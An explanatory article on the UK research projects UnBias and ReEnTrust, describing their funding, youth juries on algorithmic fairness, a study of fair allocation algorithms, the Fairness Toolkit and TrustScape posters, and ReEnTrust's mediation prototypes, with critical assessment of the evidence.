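# UnBias and ReEnTrust: two UK research projects on bias and trust in algorithms

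## What were UnBias and ReEnTrust, and who funded and ran them?

UnBias and ReEnTrust were two British research projects about the algorithms that choose what people see online. The University of Nottingham led UnBias, which ran from September 2016 to December 2018. The University of Oxford led its successor, ReEnTrust, which ran from December 2018 to May 2021. Researchers at Nottingham, Oxford and the University of Edinburgh worked on both projects. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main UK public funder of research in those fields, paid for both. UnBias's full title was "UnBias: Emancipating Users Against Algorithmic Biases for a Trusted Digital Economy", and ReEnTrust is short for "Rebuilding and Enhancing Trust in Algorithms".

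### The problem

A social media feed, a page of search results and a shop's row of recommended products all work in roughly the same way. Software gathers data about a user, scores items by how well they seem to suit that user, and shows the highest scorers first. The user sees the list but not the scoring. *UnBias*, from Horizon Digital Economy Research, starts from the fact that outsiders knew little about how Amazon picked products that shoppers turned out to want, or how Facebook decided which news to show each user. Horizon is the Nottingham institute that led the project.

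UnBias' longer statement of purpose, *Our Mission*, argued that no algorithm is neutral, because anyone who makes something makes choices that affect the result. Companies nonetheless claim that automated selections are fair because they come from data. The researchers thought this a poor argument, since human judgements ultimately come from data too. They pointed to the row over possible political bias in Facebook's Trending Topics, a list of popular news stories. Critics blamed the human editors, although algorithms did at least 95% of the selecting.

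They also argued that any claim that an algorithm is more trustworthy than a person must rest on auditability, which means that somebody can in principle inspect the code, identify the inputs and follow the steps to the output. UK data protection law already gave people a right to information about the reasoning behind automated decisions, but in practice users got almost none. Companies guarded their algorithms as intellectual property, and some systems had so many parameters that their own designers struggled to explain a given result. Publishing the code wouldn't have helped most people, because they couldn't have read it. The team instead wanted "meaningful transparency", which is information about an algorithm that the people it affects can understand and use.

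Algorithms are harder to audit than this suggests. In April 2017 the Nottingham and Oxford researchers submitted *Algorithms in decision-making*, written evidence from Horizon Digital Economy Research, to a parliamentary inquiry. They pointed out that the behaviour of a system that learns depends on its training data as well as its code. Companies increasingly take an algorithm from a software package or a cloud service and train it on their own data, so nobody sees the code and the data together. An auditor therefore can't reconstruct a decision from the code alone.

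### The money

Since 2018, EPSRC has been part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that brings the UK research councils together. EPSRC funded both projects through a programme called Trust, Identity, Privacy and Security in the Digital Economy (TIPS), which made two calls for proposals. According to Bournemouth University's *Latest funding opportunities* (2015), the research councils' joint Digital Economy theme and the cyber security strand of their partnership on conflict and crime funded the first call. It closed at 4 p.m. on 13 October 2015 (HDI, 2015).

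Some winners had learned of their awards by the following April. Surrey Business School's *Trust and Vulnerability in a Digital Economy* (2016) announces an award of over £1.2 million, to be shared by four universities over 24 months. UnBias began that September. The second call, in 2018, gave almost £11 million over three years to 11 projects, including ReEnTrust, according to the University of Oxford's *Online tool to help establish trust in AI*.

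The University of Nottingham put the UnBias grant at £1.4 million and the ReEnTrust grant at £980,606 in *Protecting the rights of young people within the digital space*, a case study it submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the periodic national assessment of university research. Oxford similarly describes the ReEnTrust grant as "almost £1 million".

The UnBias figure is a round number and may not be reliable, since sources disagree about the funding of an earlier project, CaSMa. Nottingham's case study gives £300,000, but the University of Nottingham's *Protecting our rights to privacy and digital dignity* (2015) gives more than £400,000. UK research councils normally pay 80% of a project's full cost, and a university can quote either the cost or the award, which may explain part of the gap. Even at £1.4 million, UnBias was not much bigger than the Surrey project from the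 same call. ReEnTrust was about average for its round.

### UnBias and its predecessor

UnBias took its youth jury method from an earlier project, Citizen-centric Approaches to Social Media Analysis (CaSMa), according to UKRI's grant record, *CaSMa*. Horizon led the two-year project from 2014 to 2016, with money from the Economic and Social Research Council, and studied the ethics of using people's social media data for research and profit. In a youth jury, young people discuss examples of a digital problem in a facilitated session and recommend what to do about it. CaSMa ran 18 of them with iRights, a coalition for young people's rights online that later became the charity 5Rights Foundation.

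5Rights Foundation's *Youth Juries* says the charity commissioned academics from both Leeds and Nottingham to run the juries, which took place in London, Leeds and Nottingham. Stephen Coleman at Leeds led the analysis of the transcripts, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *iRights Youth Juries*.

UnBias had four work packages, which the team set out in its summary of findings, UnBias (2018):

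- Nottingham led the youth juries with 13- to 17-year-olds. The participants helped to produce teaching materials about the algorithms that filter and recommend.
- Edinburgh led a series of design workshops and hackathons (short, intensive design competitions) on the difficulties of building a fair algorithm, for example when it has to share out something scarce and can't satisfy everybody.
- Oxford led the fieldwork, in which researchers observed people using online platforms.
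- Oxford and Nottingham together led the policy work, through discussion groups that brought in industry, regulators, charities, teachers and members of the public.

The juries were discussion groups, so they showed what people think about algorithms, which may differ a good deal from what they do when using one. Oxford's fieldwork helps fill this gap through observation. But the UnBias team acknowledges that it is still very difficult to trace a platform's effect on people exactly, because they apply their own practical reasoning to what it shows them and the effect is never simply mechanical.

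Derek McAuley, the director of Horizon, was principal investigator, responsible to the funder for the grant. Ansgar Koene and Elvira Perez Vallejos were co-investigators at Nottingham, where Liz Dowthwaite, Virginia Portillo, Helen Creswick and Monica Cano also worked on the project. Marina Jirotka, Helena Webb and Menisha Patel made up the Oxford team, in the university's Human Centred Computing group. Michael Rovatsos, Alan Davoust and Sofia Ceppi worked at Edinburgh's Centre for Intelligent Systems and their Applications. Giles Lane of the creative studio Proboscis worked with all three universities. The team included people from outside computer science, such as Perez Vallejos, who had come from research on speech, hearing and mental health, according to her profile on the UnBias site.

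### ReEnTrust

The same three universities ran ReEnTrust under the second TIPS grant, this time with Oxford leading and Jirotka in charge. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *ReEnTrust* dates the project from 1 December 2018 to 31 May 2021, overlapping with the last month of UnBias. Nottingham's REF case study gives 2020 as the end date, but Horizon Digital Economy Research's *ReEntrust project*, a notice written after the project finished, repeats the 2021 date.

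UnBias had studied bias and fairness. ReEnTrust started from the view that people stop trusting a platform because they do not know when to trust its algorithms' output. The team asked what users expect and require before they will trust an algorithmic system again after losing trust in it. It also asked whether technology can rebuild that trust, by embedding values in the algorithms that recommend, predict and filter, and by letting everyone with a stake in them debate their design. Finally, it asked how much technology can do before policy, regulation or education is needed. The team deserves credit for asking about the limits of technology from the start, since a project with a tool to build has an obvious motive to assume that tools work.

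Edinburgh took on the computing and was to develop techniques for examining the values inside an algorithm, as well as a prototype online tool where users could debate an algorithm's failures and agree on how to fix them. Oxford and Nottingham studied how trust in platforms breaks down and recovers, and worked out how to involve users in the design. Industrial and other outside partners were to keep the work close to real cases. Many of the UnBias researchers stayed on. The publication list on the University of Oxford's *ReEnTrust* page includes papers by Dowthwaite, Creswick, Portillo, Patel, Perez Vallejos and Koene, and by a newcomer, Jun Zhao.

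### Bias that a task requires

Any algorithm that ranks things favours some over others, so the UnBias team needed to distinguish the bias it objected to from other bias. In its 2017 evidence to Parliament, the team called a bias operationally justified when the algorithm has to favour certain people or items to do the task somebody wants from it. Its example was a system for assigning medical priority, which has to pick out and favour frail people to be useful. If the algorithm could do its task without the bias, the bias is not operationally justified. The researchers added that such biases are often unintended and go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

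Koene repeated the definition almost word for word that September for a House of Lords committee. Koene (2017), in *Written evidence (AIC0208)*, also described a case that fits the unjustified kind. Joy Buolamwini, an African-American researcher at MIT, had to wear a white mask because generic face-recognition software often failed to detect her face. Nothing about the task of finding faces called for missing hers. Koene's explanation was that developers unintentionally get systems working best for people like themselves.

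These examples are easy because everyone agrees on the task. When people disagree, the definition doesn't settle who decides what the task requires. If a hospital wants to get the most years of life out of a scarce treatment, its algorithm might put frail patients last, and that preference would be operationally justified too. If a company says its news feed's task is to keep people scrolling, the task may require a preference for posts that make them angry. The company that owns an algorithm normally sets its task, so the definition, read literally, lets a platform justify many such preferences.

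In its evidence to Parliament, the team calls for researchers to consult the many groups with a stake in an algorithm and to study what has actually happened to people. It also warns that a completely unbiased algorithm is difficult and sometimes impossible to build, and is an unrealistic goal. Consulting these groups moves the decision away from the company, at least on paper, but it doesn't settle whose view should prevail when they disagree. The project's own stakeholders ran into the same difficulty. A conference poster, UnBias (2017), lists a balance between individual and socio-cultural values among the criteria for fairness, followed directly by the open problem of how to weigh the socio-cultural ones.

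Two other criteria on that poster complicate the definition. One is that ethical precautions matter more than higher accuracy. If that is right, a bias can help an algorithm do its job and still be unacceptable, so operational justification is not enough to make it fair. The other is that people's sense of fairness depends on what they are trying to do at the time, so they need to be able to tune the algorithm themselves. Letting users set the task in this way is plausible for film recommendations, but it would not work for medical priority, where every patient would presumably tune the system in their own favour.

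### Responsible research, trust and trustworthiness

This habit of consulting widely is called responsible research and innovation (RRI). It means involving the people a piece of research will affect, and considering its likely social effects, while there is still time to change the work. RRI was a speciality of Jirotka's group at Oxford. UnBias followed its spirit from the start. *Building And Engaging With Multi-stakeholder Panels For Developing Policy Recommendations*, from Horizon Digital Economy Research, describes the project's process as open and involving teachers, campaigners, regulators, industry and the public. ReEnTrust promised an RRI framework as one of its results.

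RRI is an awkward fit for this subject because it suits researchers who control the technology they study and can change it when people object. Neither project controlled Facebook's feed or Amazon's recommendations. Participants could reshape the teaching materials and the prototype tool, but the researchers had to persuade companies or regulators to change the platforms themselves.

ReEnTrust also depends on a distinction its title doesn't make, between users' trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that trust. People may rely on a bad system or refuse a good one. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) write in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* that people can reasonably rely on a system's outputs, or reject them, only if they have judged its trustworthiness accurately.

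UnBias's mission statement concerns how citizens can judge the trustworthiness and fairness of systems that rely on algorithms. ReEnTrust's stated aim was for platforms to "regain user trust". This is a riskier goal, because a platform can regain trust through better public relations. It also doesn't quite match the project's diagnosis that people don't know when to trust an algorithm. People in that position need better judgement, which will sometimes lead them to trust a platform less. The planned "trust index", a rating to help users assess platforms, was at least meant to support that judgement.

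At a parliamentary roundtable reported by Policy Connect, Jirotka said that trust lay in citizens' understanding of a system's purpose and of how organisations use their data. Such understanding would help people judge whether to trust a system. ReEnTrust's policy brief, *Rebuilding and enhancing trust in algorithms*, is less consistent. It calls for a regulator or an accredited third party to certify algorithms with a significant impact on people, which would check whether a system deserves trust. But it also recommends keeping a human in the loop because this could produce trust and "true buy in from users". A human reviewer who approved every decision might produce the same buy-in without improving the decisions.

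## What did young people and other participants say about algorithms and fairness?

The UnBias team learned what young people think mainly from its youth juries. According to its report for jurors, the team ran 27 juries with over 250 people, mostly aged 13 to 17. The first 14, in February and March 2017, were largely discussion, while the other 13, between November 2017 and April 2018, used activities. *A call to action* (Portillo, Dowthwaite and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the juries, but it counts 25 sessions and 260 participants. It probably leaves out the two pilots that the team ran in November 2017.

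### A youth jury, step by step

A jury lasted two hours and had about ten members. Dowthwaite, Creswick and colleagues (2020), in *It's Your Private Information. It's Your Life*, describe how the activity-based version went:

1. The jurors filled in a questionnaire about what they already knew.
2. They mapped what they did online and drew their own "filter bubble", the narrow range of things a site shows someone because of their past behaviour. The facilitator introduced a covered black box with a slot in it, which stood for an algorithm that takes in data out of sight.
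3. The facilitator laid out 45 cards, each naming a kind of data that a platform might collect, such as hobbies, sexuality or current location. The group discussed what a company could infer by combining them. For example, someone who spends 8:30 to 3:15 in the same place every weekday has probably revealed their school.
4. Each juror got a few cards from a second set and had to say how free platforms make money. The cards turned out to have pictures of currency on the back. Jurors then held up the card most valuable to them and the one most valuable to a company, and the cards went into the box.
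5. After a break, the group heard about an algorithm that had done harm. Either a pupil had seen adverts for an essay-writing service and been excluded from school, or Netflix had shown a young child unsuitable content. The jurors discussed who was to blame and voted on it.
6. They went back to the box to discuss what they would want to know about an algorithm, made recommendations and filled in a second questionnaire.

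The earlier juries covered similar topics, but with slides and a facilitated discussion. *UnBias Youth Juries* (Dowthwaite, Creswick and colleagues, 2018) explains that feedback on those sessions suggested using interactive tasks, which might encourage more debate.

The team also set up a youth advisory group, and UnBias describes four members aged 16 to 18 who met the researchers in a café. The members wanted each jury to begin with teaching about fairness in algorithms so that jurors would feel more able to give an opinion. They simplified the questionnaires, helped to design the currency cards and the filter bubble task, and made the scenarios relevant to a wider range of ages. They removed a vote on the fair outcome of each scenario because jurors in small groups were embarrassed to vote in front of everyone. The vote on who was to blame seems to have remained.

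### What the jurors wanted

*Young people's policy recommendations on algorithm fairness* (Perez Vallejos, Koene and colleagues, 2017) reported early on that jurors wanted more transparency, more options and more control over how algorithms use their data. In its summary of findings, UnBias reports that 84.3% of questionnaire respondents wanted more control over their personal data online and 65.6% wanted more influence over how digital services are run. Only 44.8% thought anyone would listen to young people about the internet they want. At the end, 93.8% said they had come up with ideas for making the internet better for young people.

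A fifth figure is ambiguous. The summary states that jurors felt they couldn't control what happens to them and their data, and adds "40.7% agree, 11.9% neutral agree", but it doesn't give the question. If jurors were responding to "I can't control this", about 47% disagreed, and the summary has the result backwards. If they were responding to "I can control this", about 47% felt that they lacked control, which fits the summary better. The second reading is therefore more likely, but on either reading fewer than half of the jurors said that they lacked control.

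Portillo and colleagues found that 80.4% of jurors used search engines several times a day, but 45.4% knew only a little about how these rank information and 24.2% knew not much or nothing. The jurors were divided about personalisation. While 49.2% wanted more of it, 45.0% agreed that websites should not influence which information users get. These could be largely different people, but the discussions suggest that the two groups overlap, because many jurors were happy for an algorithm to pick their music and films but uneasy about it picking their news.

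Most jurors would share their shoe size or taste in music but not their home address, location or health information. They mostly feared other people, such as stalkers and hackers. One juror thought it wouldn't matter if "some random, like, robot" had their information. Dowthwaite and colleagues call this a critical gap in the jurors' knowledge, which seems a little harsh, since a teenager who worries more about a stalker than an advertiser isn't obviously confused. Some jurors also saw the risks of profiling, including one who feared that employers would think less of anyone from their school.

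The jurors' recommendations fell under four headings.

The most widely shared complaint was about terms and conditions. *They don't really listen to people* (Creswick, Dowthwaite and colleagues, 2019) reports overwhelming agreement across the first 14 juries that terms needed to improve. Jurors wanted simple language, bullet points, a clear statement of who buys their data, and tick boxes for refusing parts of the agreement. One juror would accept ten bullet points, while another would read three at most. Another suggested that platforms email users after selling their data and let them withdraw it, but make the process slow enough to put most people off so that the company could still make money.

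Clearer terms would help only up to a point, because some users also need a real option to refuse. One juror had tried to refuse a site's terms and found they couldn't sign up. Another said people don't want to know what the terms are, because their friends use the site and they will use it anyway.

Jurors wanted to be able to switch algorithms off or adjust them to their own preferences. One pointed to Amazon, which lets shoppers correct a recommendation and asks why they didn't want it.

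Many participants wanted stricter rules for adverts, algorithms and fake news. In the activity-based juries, 72.4% agreed that government should do more to keep the internet safe and neutral. One juror doubted that regulation could work, because people disagree about what is ethical.

Jurors wanted schools to teach how algorithms work and how they affect people, perhaps in IT or in personal and social education. Their own schooling had mostly covered dangers from other users.

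Most jurors saw little use in publishing code. Facilitators showed them a flowchart, a picture of some code and the equation that Facebook used to explain EdgeRank, the algorithm behind its news feed. Jurors had mixed opinions of the flowchart and equation. They said that almost nobody would be able to read the code, that it would overwhelm users with irrelevant detail and that hackers might exploit it. "Don't release the code, release what the code does", one said. Another thought that a platform would have done what people asked if it published its code, since explaining it to everybody was almost impossible.

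These are good reasons to think that code is a poor explanation for users. An auditor or a journalist might still be able to use the code on users' behalf, which is a separate argument for publishing it.

### How good is the evidence?

Dowthwaite and colleagues explain that the team held juries, instead of just sending out a survey, to learn what shapes young people's opinions and whether discussion or new information changes them. They chose the word "jury" to give participants a sense of responsibility. Creswick and colleagues add that adults easily misjudge what teenagers will understand, and that assuming teenagers have nothing to contribute may itself be an injustice. A survey would also have asked many people about something they had barely heard of.

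But the same features make the percentages a poor guide to what British teenagers in general think. Jurors in the analysed juries were recruited through newsletters and emails to schools in the Midlands, met at those schools or the university, and received a shopping voucher. *A comparison of presentation methods for conducting youth juries* (Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2019), a study of the earlier 5Rights juries, accepts that people who sign up may already be interested in the subject. The public advert for two UnBias juries in November 2017 would have encouraged this. It was titled "Who is in charge? You or the algorithm?", and UnBias offered participants the chance to "add your voice to a high-profile campaign on digital rights".

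Facilitators had instructions to stay neutral and to tell jurors that there were no right answers, but the materials probably raised the number of jurors who wanted more control. Before the final questionnaire, jurors in the activity-based sessions had seen 45 kinds of data that companies might hold on them, learned that companies sell such data, and discussed a child whom an algorithm had harmed. A teacher was also in the room throughout, which may have made some jurors more careful about what they said.

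The finding about code has a similar problem. The jurors' conclusion closely matches the team's view that people need "meaningful transparency", not source code, and jurors in the first juries were explicitly asked what meaningful transparency was. Creswick and colleagues acknowledge the general worry that this kind of research can fit young people's views to an agenda adults have already set. The jurors gave their own reasons, so they weren't just repeating what they had heard, but their agreement is weaker support for the team's position than it looks.

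The evidence that jurors learned something is weaker still. In the report to jurors, 95.8% said they had learned at least something about how the internet affects their lives. This was their own impression at the end of a session, and the team did not run a comparison group that had an ordinary lesson or no lesson. The 5Rights study compared two groups, 216 people in total, and found no major difference between those who watched live actors and those who watched the same scenes on video. That is useful to anyone who can't afford actors, but it can't show what a jury achieves because everyone in the study attended one.

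The researchers analysed the discussions more carefully. One coded every transcript, and three others independently coded a random few to check the results. But Dowthwaite and colleagues say they concentrated on negative reactions to data collection because these led to more recommendations, so the quotations may not reflect the balance of opinion.

The complaint about terms and conditions is the most reliable finding, because it came up in every early jury and matches research on adults. Portillo and colleagues conclude that the jurors' demands in general differ little from those of older people. This similarity makes the demands more credible, but it also means the juries found less that was distinctive about young people than the project's focus on them might suggest.

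### Choosing a fair algorithm

The juries showed that participants wanted fairer algorithms, but did not settle what a fair algorithm would do. In *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm*, Webb, Patel and colleagues (2019) put that question to 39 adults in four groups: nine computer science undergraduates, seven computer science postgraduates or researchers, ten people with postgraduate experience in social science or law, and 13 professionals from UnBias's stakeholder panel.

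Maximising total happiness can conflict with protecting the worse-off person, as an invented example shows. Ann and Bo must each take a different coursework topic, X or Y. Ann rates X at 10 and Y at 4, while Bo rates X at 5 and Y at 1. If Ann gets X and Bo gets Y, their ratings total 11, but Bo has a topic he rates at 1. If they swap, the total falls to 9, but the lower rating rises to 4. An algorithm designed to maximise total happiness picks the first arrangement, and one designed to protect the worse-off person picks the second.

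The real task had 34 students and 34 topics. Each student had rated every topic from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), with 4 meaning indifferent. The researchers ran five algorithms on these genuine ratings and measured the "total utility" and "total distance" of each result. Total utility is the sum of the ratings that students gave to the topics they were assigned. Total distance measures inequality by adding up the gaps between each student's rating and everybody else's.

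| Algorithm | What it does | Total utility | Average rating | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Minimises distance, but keeps at least 70% of the highest possible total utility | 168 | 4.9 | 252 |
| A2 | Makes the worst-off student as happy as possible, with the same 70% guarantee | 185 | 5.4 | 1,454 |
| A3 | Maximises total utility | 213 | 6.3 | 994 |
| A4 | Makes the worst-off student as happy as possible | 178 | 5.2 | 1,452 |
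| A5 | Minimises distance | 136 | 4.0 | 132 |

Given these totals, A5 must have left 32 students indifferent, one slightly happy and one slightly unhappy. A1 must have made 30 students slightly happy and one happy, and left three indifferent. So A5 achieved the most equal result by giving almost everyone a topic they didn't care about, while A1's slightly less equal result would have pleased nearly all of them.

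The guarantee in A2 made no difference to the worst-off student. Seventy per cent of 213 is about 149, and A4 reached 178 without any guarantee. A2 and A4 must therefore have given the worst-off student the same rating, so the participants really had fewer than five distinct ideas of fairness to choose from. Both algorithms also produced more inequality overall than A3, because protecting the worst-off student does not keep the other students' ratings close together.

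Participants first saw only the results. They wrote down the algorithm or algorithms they preferred most and least, and discussed them for 10 to 20 minutes. Then they read a short explanation of what each algorithm optimised, chose again and had another discussion.

A3 was the most popular algorithm, with 27 selections in the first round and 24 in the second, but almost half of the selections went to other algorithms. Opinion about the worst algorithm was similarly divided. About 30% of the first-round selections were not repeated in the second round, when algorithms that balanced two aims gained support. Eight people changed their favourite to the algorithm they had liked least.

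Transparency may have changed the participants' minds, but so may the discussion, in which they argued with each other for up to 20 minutes. Webb and colleagues accept that the design can't separate the two effects. A group that had the discussion without the explanation would have helped. The sample was also small and highly educated, and the quantitative results were not statistically significant.

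The reasons people gave are more informative than the counts. Almost everyone talked about fairness, but some meant a roughly equal result, while others accepted inequality as long as nobody was very unhappy. One objected that none of the algorithms considered whether a student deserved a better topic. Participants asked for information about the students and the course more often than for technical detail. One was content with A3 because getting a dull project is "not that big of a deal", and might presumably have chosen differently if the algorithm were allocating hospital beds.

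This is a problem for the idea of operationally justified bias, which allows an algorithm the preferences that its task requires. The participants all had the same task and data but disagreed about which preferences the task required. Webb and colleagues are more hopeful that people can agree on which algorithms are definitely unfair. The study gives only limited support for this, because participants found unfairness easier to describe but were also divided in their least preferred choices.

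The researchers later gave a slightly altered version to a larger and broader sample. In the initial results, preferences clustered by nationality, apparently in line with the ethos of each country's education system. If further results confirm this pattern, a single algorithm used in many countries is unlikely to seem fair to all of a platform's users.

### Professionals and observed users

UnBias held its first stakeholder panel workshop, with 25 people, on 3 February 2017 and a second that June. Participants from industry often saw algorithms as commercially sensitive property, while those from campaign groups often called for more openness.

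The professionals shared many of the jurors' complaints, such as inaccurate and patronising personalisation. They also raised problems that individual users are less likely to notice. People may assume that the top search result reflects reality, when it is the output of a calculation. They also have few alternatives when a handful of companies dominate. Some panel members pointed out that free services have to be paid for somehow, so users who want more privacy may have to give up something else.

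The professionals' remedies relied more on institutions than the jurors' did. UnBias recorded suggestions to treat platforms like public service broadcasters, which are responsible for what they broadcast, or like casinos, which must watch for signs of problem gambling. Others proposed a quality mark for trusted content, or a fairness test that every algorithm would have to pass. The allocation study shows how hard such a test would be to write. Its participants, who included 13 of these professionals, could not agree on a single fair way to hand out coursework.

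One juror felt that platforms were "controlling you", but there is reason to doubt that algorithms simply control people. In Oxford's observations of people browsing, users applied their own reasoning to what they saw. Jurors said they scrolled past adverts, installed blockers, switched browsers and looked up doubtful news stories elsewhere, although some found that the adverts kept coming. The summary of findings gives no figures for the observations, so they do not show how much influence algorithms have.

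## What tools did the projects make, and is there evidence that they work?

UnBias's main product was the Fairness Toolkit, a set of printed materials that help groups talk about algorithms. Giles Lane designed it at the studio Proboscis, with help from young people and stakeholders. Alice Angus illustrated it and Alex Murdoch devised some of the exercises. Koene (2018) announced the launch on 6 September 2018 in *UnBias Fairness Toolkit*. The kit is free to download and print. ReEnTrust set out to build software that would help users and platforms settle their differences.

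### The Fairness Toolkit

According to UnBias, the kit has five parts:

- The handbook introduces the other parts and explains how to start using them.
- The Awareness Cards are a deck of 63 cards for games and discussions about bias in algorithms.
- The TrustScape is a poster on which people draw a worry about the online world and what they would like done about it.
- The MetaMap is a second poster, on which someone from industry, government, a regulator or a research group answers a TrustScape.
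- Two value perception worksheets, one for participants and one for industry, help people to assess whether using the kit was worthwhile. Both use a grid of motivations, opportunities, costs and values.

The cards come in eight suits, which UnBias (2019) lists in a booklet for group leaders. There are 12 cards on kinds of data, 12 on real cases of algorithmic bias, ten on values and motives, eight on legal rights and four on factors that influence decisions. Another eight contain group exercises by an expert in improvisational theatre, and one card defines "algorithm". The last eight are the Process cards, which players use to act out the role of the algorithm.

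A group playing a Process card such as "Hiring Staff" first decides what its algorithm is for and whom it should favour. The group picks out every data card that might be useful, then chooses three types of data that the algorithm needs and five more that would improve it. The players then use the other suits to criticise the algorithm, asking whether it discriminates, which rights it might violate and what someone with different values could do with it.

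With the "Spread a Rumour" card, the values a group has drawn can change the rumour's purpose. A group might try to convince people that a high street shop is about to close. Players holding "Tradition" might spread the rumour to rally support for local shops, whereas players holding "Commerce" and "Power" might want to drive customers away. This is a good way to teach the project's claim that no algorithm is neutral, because players have to make the choices themselves before they criticise them.

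*TrustScapes* (Ito-Jaeger, Lane and colleagues, 2023) describes how young people helped to design the poster. The team worked with 20 pupils from a girls' school in inner London, 12 from a mixed school in Greater London, and five young women at a community centre who were not in work, education or training. Each group attended two two-hour workshops. In the first, participants drew a large mind map of what they did online and what they understood by "algorithm". In the second, they worked out what a TrustScape might look like and suggested keywords and pictures for it.

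Many of these participants felt they could not change anything, knew little about their legal rights and struggled to say what should improve. They spoke more openly once they saw that the facilitators wanted to hear from them, and drawings and stickers also helped. The finished poster therefore comes with keywords and sketches that people can print as stickers, so nobody has to start from a blank page.

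The researchers then tested the poster with a panel of experts, a small group of London undergraduates and the project's youth advisory group. The testers followed the instructions easily and asked for only small changes, such as replacing unfamiliar words. Ito-Jaeger and colleagues report that the poster helped young people express their concerns and gave them confidence, but they rightly call this evidence anecdotal.

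### From a worry to a reply

The two posters, the TrustScape and the MetaMap, were meant to work as an exchange. For example, a 15-year-old who can't open a game without agreeing to share her location could fill in a TrustScape. She would answer its four prompts by describing the experience, illustrating what matters to her about it, saying how she thinks companies and authorities are dealing with such problems, and drawing what she would ideally like done. UnBias would publish her poster on its website, Twitter and Instagram. An official at a regulator could then choose it, attach it to a MetaMap and write a response, which UnBias would also publish. The team wanted the published response to show young people that somebody had listened to them.

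The first half of the exchange took place. UnBias's website has 14 numbered TrustScapes, which Helena Webb of the Oxford team posted between 28 August and 31 October 2018. The labels on *TrustScape 004* (Webb, 2018) include data mining, exploitation and better security, while those on *TRUSTSCAPE 014* (Webb, 2018) include surveillance, the selling of personal data and personalised adverts. The website attributes the posters to people who used the toolkit but does not give their ages, so adults may have drawn some of them.

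The second half seems to have failed. In June 2025 the website's MetaMaps category still held only one post, Koene's announcement of the toolkit, so the site shows no published answer from industry, government or anyone else. Some replies may have appeared on social media or reached participants privately.

The unused MetaMap matters because fewer than half of the youth jurors thought anyone would listen to young people about the internet, and this part of the kit was supposed to show that someone would. It relied on replies from officials and company employees, who gain little by answering a teenager in public and may need their employer's permission. The project ended two months after the last TrustScape went up, which left little time to chase replies. It would have been better to sign up a few named people to reply before asking for the posters.

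### What the card study measured

The University of Nottingham lists a £10,000 EPSRC grant, for 2018 to 2019, for a separate study to evaluate the cards. The Nottingham team ran two workshops with each of four age groups: 13 to 17, 18 to 29, 30 to 50, and over 65. Participants tried the cards, commented on them and helped to invent new games. This work produced the booklet for group leaders, which contains 14 games if the three versions of Snap! are counted separately. Horizon CDT's *UnBias Awareness Cards* (2019) gives the booklet's launch date as 21 July 2019.

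In questionnaires, participants rated their own knowledge before and after the two sessions, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (expert), on four subjects: how websites collect and use their data, their rights online, how algorithms work, and fairness and bias online. They also rated how far they agreed that they had enjoyed the cards and learned a lot, and that the cards were useful for encouraging debate and raising awareness. The knowledge ratings rose, and UnBias concluded that the cards were well received and "effective as educational materials".

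The second conclusion is too strong. The team measured how much people thought they knew, which can rise without their knowing more. Someone who enjoyed the session might raise their rating for "how algorithms work" from 2 to 5 and still be wrong about how a news feed ranks posts. The participants had also helped to design the games, which may have made their ratings more generous. UnBias does not report how many people took part. The study had no comparison group or later follow-up, so it can't show whether the cards teach more than an ordinary lesson or whether anyone remembered the material a month later. A £10,000 grant would not have paid for a large trial, but a ten-question quiz before and after the session would have cost almost nothing.

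The study is more useful as a guide to running a session. School-age groups preferred fast games with a winner, while one or two activities gave older adults enough to discuss for two hours. Young adults related best to cards about university places and hiring, and older adults to cards about loans and insurance. Some participants found the vocabulary difficult. These findings are modest, but teachers can use them, and eight workshops can reasonably support them.

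One of the games, "Playing the Algorithm!", may also teach players to fix bias by removing data. Players collect data cards for an algorithm they are designing and then turn over cards that name legal rights. If "Disability Rights" comes up, the player holding "Health Records" may have to give that card up. The debate about whether to give it up is valuable, but removing a type of data often doesn't remove the bias, because other data can stand in for it. Sometimes the data is also necessary. For example, the project described a medical system that favours frail patients as a justified bias, and such a system could hardly work without health records.

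### Later uses of the toolkit

The team kept using the cards after the launch. Horizon Digital Economy Research lists a workshop for people in the media industry, held with News UK and the consultancy Fluxx, and a stall at a science festival. Koene used the cards in a session on "algorithmic literacy" at EuroDIG 2019, a European meeting on internet governance, and planned another session for the MyData conference in Helsinki.

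Researchers took up the TrustScape too, mostly for health technology. Ito-Jaeger and colleagues used it in focus groups to discuss chatbots that offer a kind of therapy. The 20 participants included users of digital mental health services, computer scientists and medical students. They ran a second set online, about AI in health apps. Ito-Jaeger and colleagues recommend the method partly because a session takes one and a half to two hours, whereas a citizens' jury can take three to five days.

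*Young People's Trust in Cocreated Web-Based Resources to Promote Mental Health Literacy*, a focus group study of a mental health website, changed the third prompt from how companies and authorities are addressing a problem to how it "should be addressed by us". This small change removes the weakest part of the original scheme, because the people collecting the posters no longer need to find a stranger to answer them.

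Lane and Angus also produced a companion kit, *AI for Decision Makers*, for organisations that are planning or already using automated systems. Koene commissioned it while at the professional services firm EY, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *AI for Decision Makers*. Staff from different parts of an organisation use the kit to map a system against the organisation's mission, values and ethics, to find out where they conflict and who is responsible for what. Science Gallery London's *Unbias AI For Decision Makers* offers a free version to print at home.

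The companion kit has a more promising audience in one respect, because managers who are about to buy an unfair algorithm can alter it, unlike teenagers who spot one. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, called the kit the best communication in the area he had seen. His praise is evidence that the kit is clear, but not that it has changed any organisation's decisions.

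### What ReEnTrust built

ReEnTrust planned an online tool for debating an algorithm's failures, which would also use AI to help mediate between users and platforms. Each side would explain its view, and the software would suggest compromises. Horizon Digital Economy Research described these as the first AI-supported mediation techniques.

The ReEnTrust team built prototypes and planned to present two of them to professionals at a London workshop on 6 December 2019, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *2nd ReEnTrust stakeholder workshop*. The "Algorithm Playground" was meant to help users understand algorithms and their results. The "Algorithm Mediation Tool" was meant to let users control and configure algorithms. The team scheduled 95 minutes for the first tool and 70 for the second, and planned to record the discussions and use them to improve the design.

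In *Rebuilding Trust*, a talk in Edinburgh a few weeks earlier, Legastelois (2019) described the mediation tool rather differently, as software that would propose a compromise satisfying the claims and preferences of both the user and the platform. A user who accepts a compromise gives something up, so this differs from giving the user control, such as by letting them configure a hotel search to put the cheapest rooms first.

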